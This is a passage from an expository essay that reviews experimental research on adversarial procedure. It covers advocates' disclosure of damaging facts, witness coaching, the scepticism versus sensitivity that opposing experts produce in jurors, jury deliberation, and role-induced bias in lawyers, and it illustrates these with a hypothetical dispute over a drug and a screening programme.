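The students who served a client were slightly more willing to pass on damaging facts when they faced another advocate. Lind and colleagues measured distortion with an index that is 0 when someone passes on the same mix of facts he found and 1 when he distorts it as much as possible. Advocates scored about 0.95 when they faced neutral investigators and 0.85 when they faced other advocates.

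One explanation is that an advocate expects his opponent to reveal the damaging facts anyway and would rather do it himself. Diamond and Zeisel note that defence lawyers often ask their own clients about a criminal record before the prosecution can. If that is what happened, the first speech was better because the advocate expected a reply.

Lind and colleagues suspect, less encouragingly, that competition led advocates to mistake some damaging facts for helpful ones. In support of this, advocates who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side also tended to pass on more of the damaging facts (a correlation of −0.60 between the estimate and the index). The judge benefits from these disclosures even if they are mistakes, but can't rely on advocates to keep making them.

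### What may neither advocate mention?

Damaska points out that both parties may have an interest in keeping a relevant fact from the judge. Suppose a cheaper version of the drug would keep the ten patients alive and leave enough money for the screening. One advocate is arguing for the expensive drug and the other for screening alone, so neither gains by mentioning the cheaper version. The judge might hear two excellent speeches without learning that there is a better option than either side's.

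A judge who can ask questions might discover the cheaper drug. But Damaska thinks active judges need to know something about the case beforehand to ask useful questions, so they form a theory early and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. A passive judge can stay undecided for longer, but can't ask for a fact she needs. The 1972 experiment couldn't compare these risks because its judges only listened.

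A reasonable compromise would be to let the judge ask questions after both advocates have spoken. In many continental trials, the professional judge questions a witness first and the lawyers add questions afterwards. Diamond and Zeisel stress that real legal systems differ less from each other than the laboratory versions do, and that the best arrangement may lie between the two extremes.

The judge also can't assume that a witness is independent of the advocate who called him. In two studies in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence Effects*, people playing lawyers interviewed witnesses before a hearing. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client, and this affected people who later judged the case without knowing about the interviews. The effect depended on the lawyer's personality, and less manipulative lawyers often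 got testimony that hurt their own clients.

This kind of influence is hard for an opponent to undo, because the witness may sincerely believe what he says. Damaska writes that a witness preparing for trial can fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake these additions for real memories. The screening advocate could cross-examine one of the patients about her symptoms, but Damaska warns that cross-examination can also make reliable testimony look doubtful.

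### Do opposing experts make judges wiser or just more doubtful?

Advocates often rely on experts, and American courts count on opposing experts to expose bad science. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court named contrary evidence and cross-examination among the safeguards against weak research that a professional judge has admitted.

An opposing expert can affect judges in two ways that are easy to confuse. The expert can increase their *scepticism*, a general loss of trust whatever the quality of the evidence, or their *sensitivity*, the ability to tell good evidence from bad. Suppose an expert testifies that the screening programme will save forty lives, basing his estimate on either a sound study or a flawed one. These invented figures show how many judges might support screening.

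| | Sound estimate | Flawed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% |
| Opposing expert makes judges sceptical | 50% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes judges sensitive | 70% | 30% |

If the estimate is flawed, support falls in both cases, so an experimenter who tested only a flawed estimate might conclude that the reply had worked. She has to vary the quality of the evidence to find out whether judges have learned to tell good evidence from bad. Likewise, a reply meant to correct for presentation is a poor remedy if it also makes judges ignore reasons.

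In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the research behind the defence expert's testimony was either sound or flawed. In some versions, a prosecution expert replied, with or without criticising the research methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, and it made no difference whether he criticised the methods or whether the defence expert's research was sound. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera says the jurors came to doubt both experts.

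Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005) reports three studies on sexual harassment, children's suggestibility and murder. Traditional opposing experts again made jurors more sceptical without making them more sensitive. Levett also tried several improvements and concluded that they might help but needed more testing.

Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces the scepticism to two assumptions. Jurors suspect that experts say what they are paid to say, and they take the disagreement as a sign that scientists have not reached a consensus. But each side chooses its own expert, so the jury will hear a disagreement even if ninety-nine scientists in a hundred agree. Inferring a lack of consensus would be sensible if the two experts had been picked at random.

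Judges who take disagreement between advocates as a sign that a question has no answer could do more harm in moral disputes than in others. A judge who hears two philosophers disagree about whether promises to the sick can be broken may give up on finding an answer and go with her first reaction. But an assigned debate always has two sides, so the advocates' disagreement is not evidence of how hard the question is.

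Scepticism also helps the advocate with the worse evidence. In the table, the drug's advocate gains 20 points by bringing in an expert who makes bad objections to a sound estimate, because judges stop trusting the estimate too. The screening advocate can show that the objections are bad, but if this only deepens the judges' distrust of experts, he regains none of those points.

### What helps judges find the flaw?

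An earlier experiment, described by Penrod and Cutler (1989) in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, had a more encouraging result. In it, 290 students watched a videotaped robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions, she had seen the robber under good conditions. In others, the robber wore a disguise and waved a gun, two weeks passed before the identification, and the police gave suggestive instructions. She also said she was 80% confident in some versions and 100% confident in others. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so jurors should have given more weight to the conditions than to her confidence.

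A defence expert who explained this had no significant effect in that experiment, but opposing experts made jurors more sceptical and more sensitive to the viewing conditions. Jurors who heard both experts also relied less on the witness's confidence and rated the eyewitness as significantly less credible. Conviction rates were 57% with no expert, 42% with opposing experts and 30% with a court-appointed expert. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 48 people, so the difference between 57% and 42% could be due to chance.

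The appointed expert gave the same testimony as the defence expert, except that the professional judge asked the questions. Even so, he made jurors sceptical but not noticeably more sensitive. Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors treated him as separate from the dispute and didn't connect his testimony with the details of the case. They admit that the result for opposing experts was unexpected, and suggest that jurors may have examined the eyewitness's evidence more closely because both sides thought it important enough to call an expert.

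*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports a review of research on eyewitness experts, which found that they increased scepticism in ten of the twelve studies done before 1995. They improved sensitivity in only two of the eight studies that could test for it. Most of these experts probably had no opponent, so scepticism can increase even without an opposing expert.

The jurors' task may explain why Penrod and Cutler's result differs from Levett and Kovera's. Once someone has explained that a disguise makes identification harder, anyone can check whether the robber wore one. Levett and Kovera's jurors had to judge whether a study was well designed, which is difficult even after an explanation. Kovera reports that jurors did become more sensitive when an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws and why these undermined the conclusion.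 Scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test.

More detail doesn't always help, though. In an earlier experiment with 538 students, also described by Penrod and Cutler, the viewing conditions had only a small effect on verdicts when no expert testified (d = 0.20). The effect was 0.94 when a defence expert explained in plain terms how memory works, but only 0.08 when he added percentages from experiments.

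#### Talking it over

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, studied what happens when jurors discuss two experts. They formed 32 mock juries of six students, who heard a man claim that chemicals at work had caused his cancer. One expert had run a sound experiment on rats, and the other had run a flawed one with no control group. Every jury heard the lawyers question both experts about their qualifications and fees, and half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker experiment.

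| Average credibility, from 1 to 6 | Sound expert | Flawed expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws pointed out, before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Flaws pointed out, after discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |
| Flaws not pointed out, before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Flaws not pointed out, after discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |

Even after hearing about the flaws, jurors at first found the two experts almost equally credible. After discussion, they trusted the sound expert more and the flawed one less, which suggests they had become sensitive to the quality of the evidence rather than sceptical of experts in general. Without the lawyer's criticism, discussion helped much less, and jurors who didn't enjoy thinking hard may even have become less accurate.

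Only 13 of the 32 juries unanimously reached the verdict that the better science supported, though some of the others ran out of time. Jurors who favoured that verdict were more likely to win over their jury if they spent more of their time on matters such as the experts' qualifications and fees. These were similar for the two experts, so the juries reached the right verdict partly for poor reasons. The same tactics could also lead a jury to the wrong verdict.

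A panel deciding about the ten patients could hear both advocates, discuss the objections and then vote. An objection such as "you are counting the same patients twice" gives the panel something definite to check. It is less clear that discussion would help them decide how much a promise counts, because no one can point to a definite error, such as a missing control group.

### Do advocates come to believe their own case?

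In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 students at two leading American law schools. In each group of three, one student argued for the government in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, another argued for the defendant, and the third played the judge. All three then predicted who would win in the real Court.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played the professional judge. The advocates were assigned their sides at random, so at least 30% of them would have made a different prediction if they had argued the other side. By the minimum-error rule, at least 15% of the advocates' predictions were wrong.

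Most of the students were assigned their role no more than about 40 minutes before making their prediction. One class was assigned it five days before and showed about the same bias. Some of the others read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the reminder.

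In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) studied beliefs that are closer to moral judgments than predictions of a court's decision are. They found that giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed what they believed about his character, his guilt and the punishment he deserved. This happened even to professional lawyers and to people who could earn money by forming accurate beliefs. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, likewise argues that playing an adversarial role distorts both how lawyers interpret evidence and what they conclude from it.

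An advocate may honestly overlook the weaknesses of her own case, as the experiments on motivated reasoning also suggested. The judge can't detect this by looking for signs of dishonesty, and may find the advocate more convincing because she is sincere.

The opponent is biased too. He will probably overrate his weaker objections, and he has no reason to look for a weakness both cases share. For example, if both advocates assume the health service can pay for only one programme, neither is likely to question the budget.

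Asking advocates to be neutral seems to do little, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case may work better. Spamann describes a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people playing the parties to a dispute made such a list before negotiating. This eliminated the bias and the failures to agree that it had caused. Those participants were trying to reach a settlement, though, and an advocate in a debate might list only trivial weaknesses if she knew that the judge would read them. To prevent this, the organisers could ask for the list before telling her which side she will argue for.
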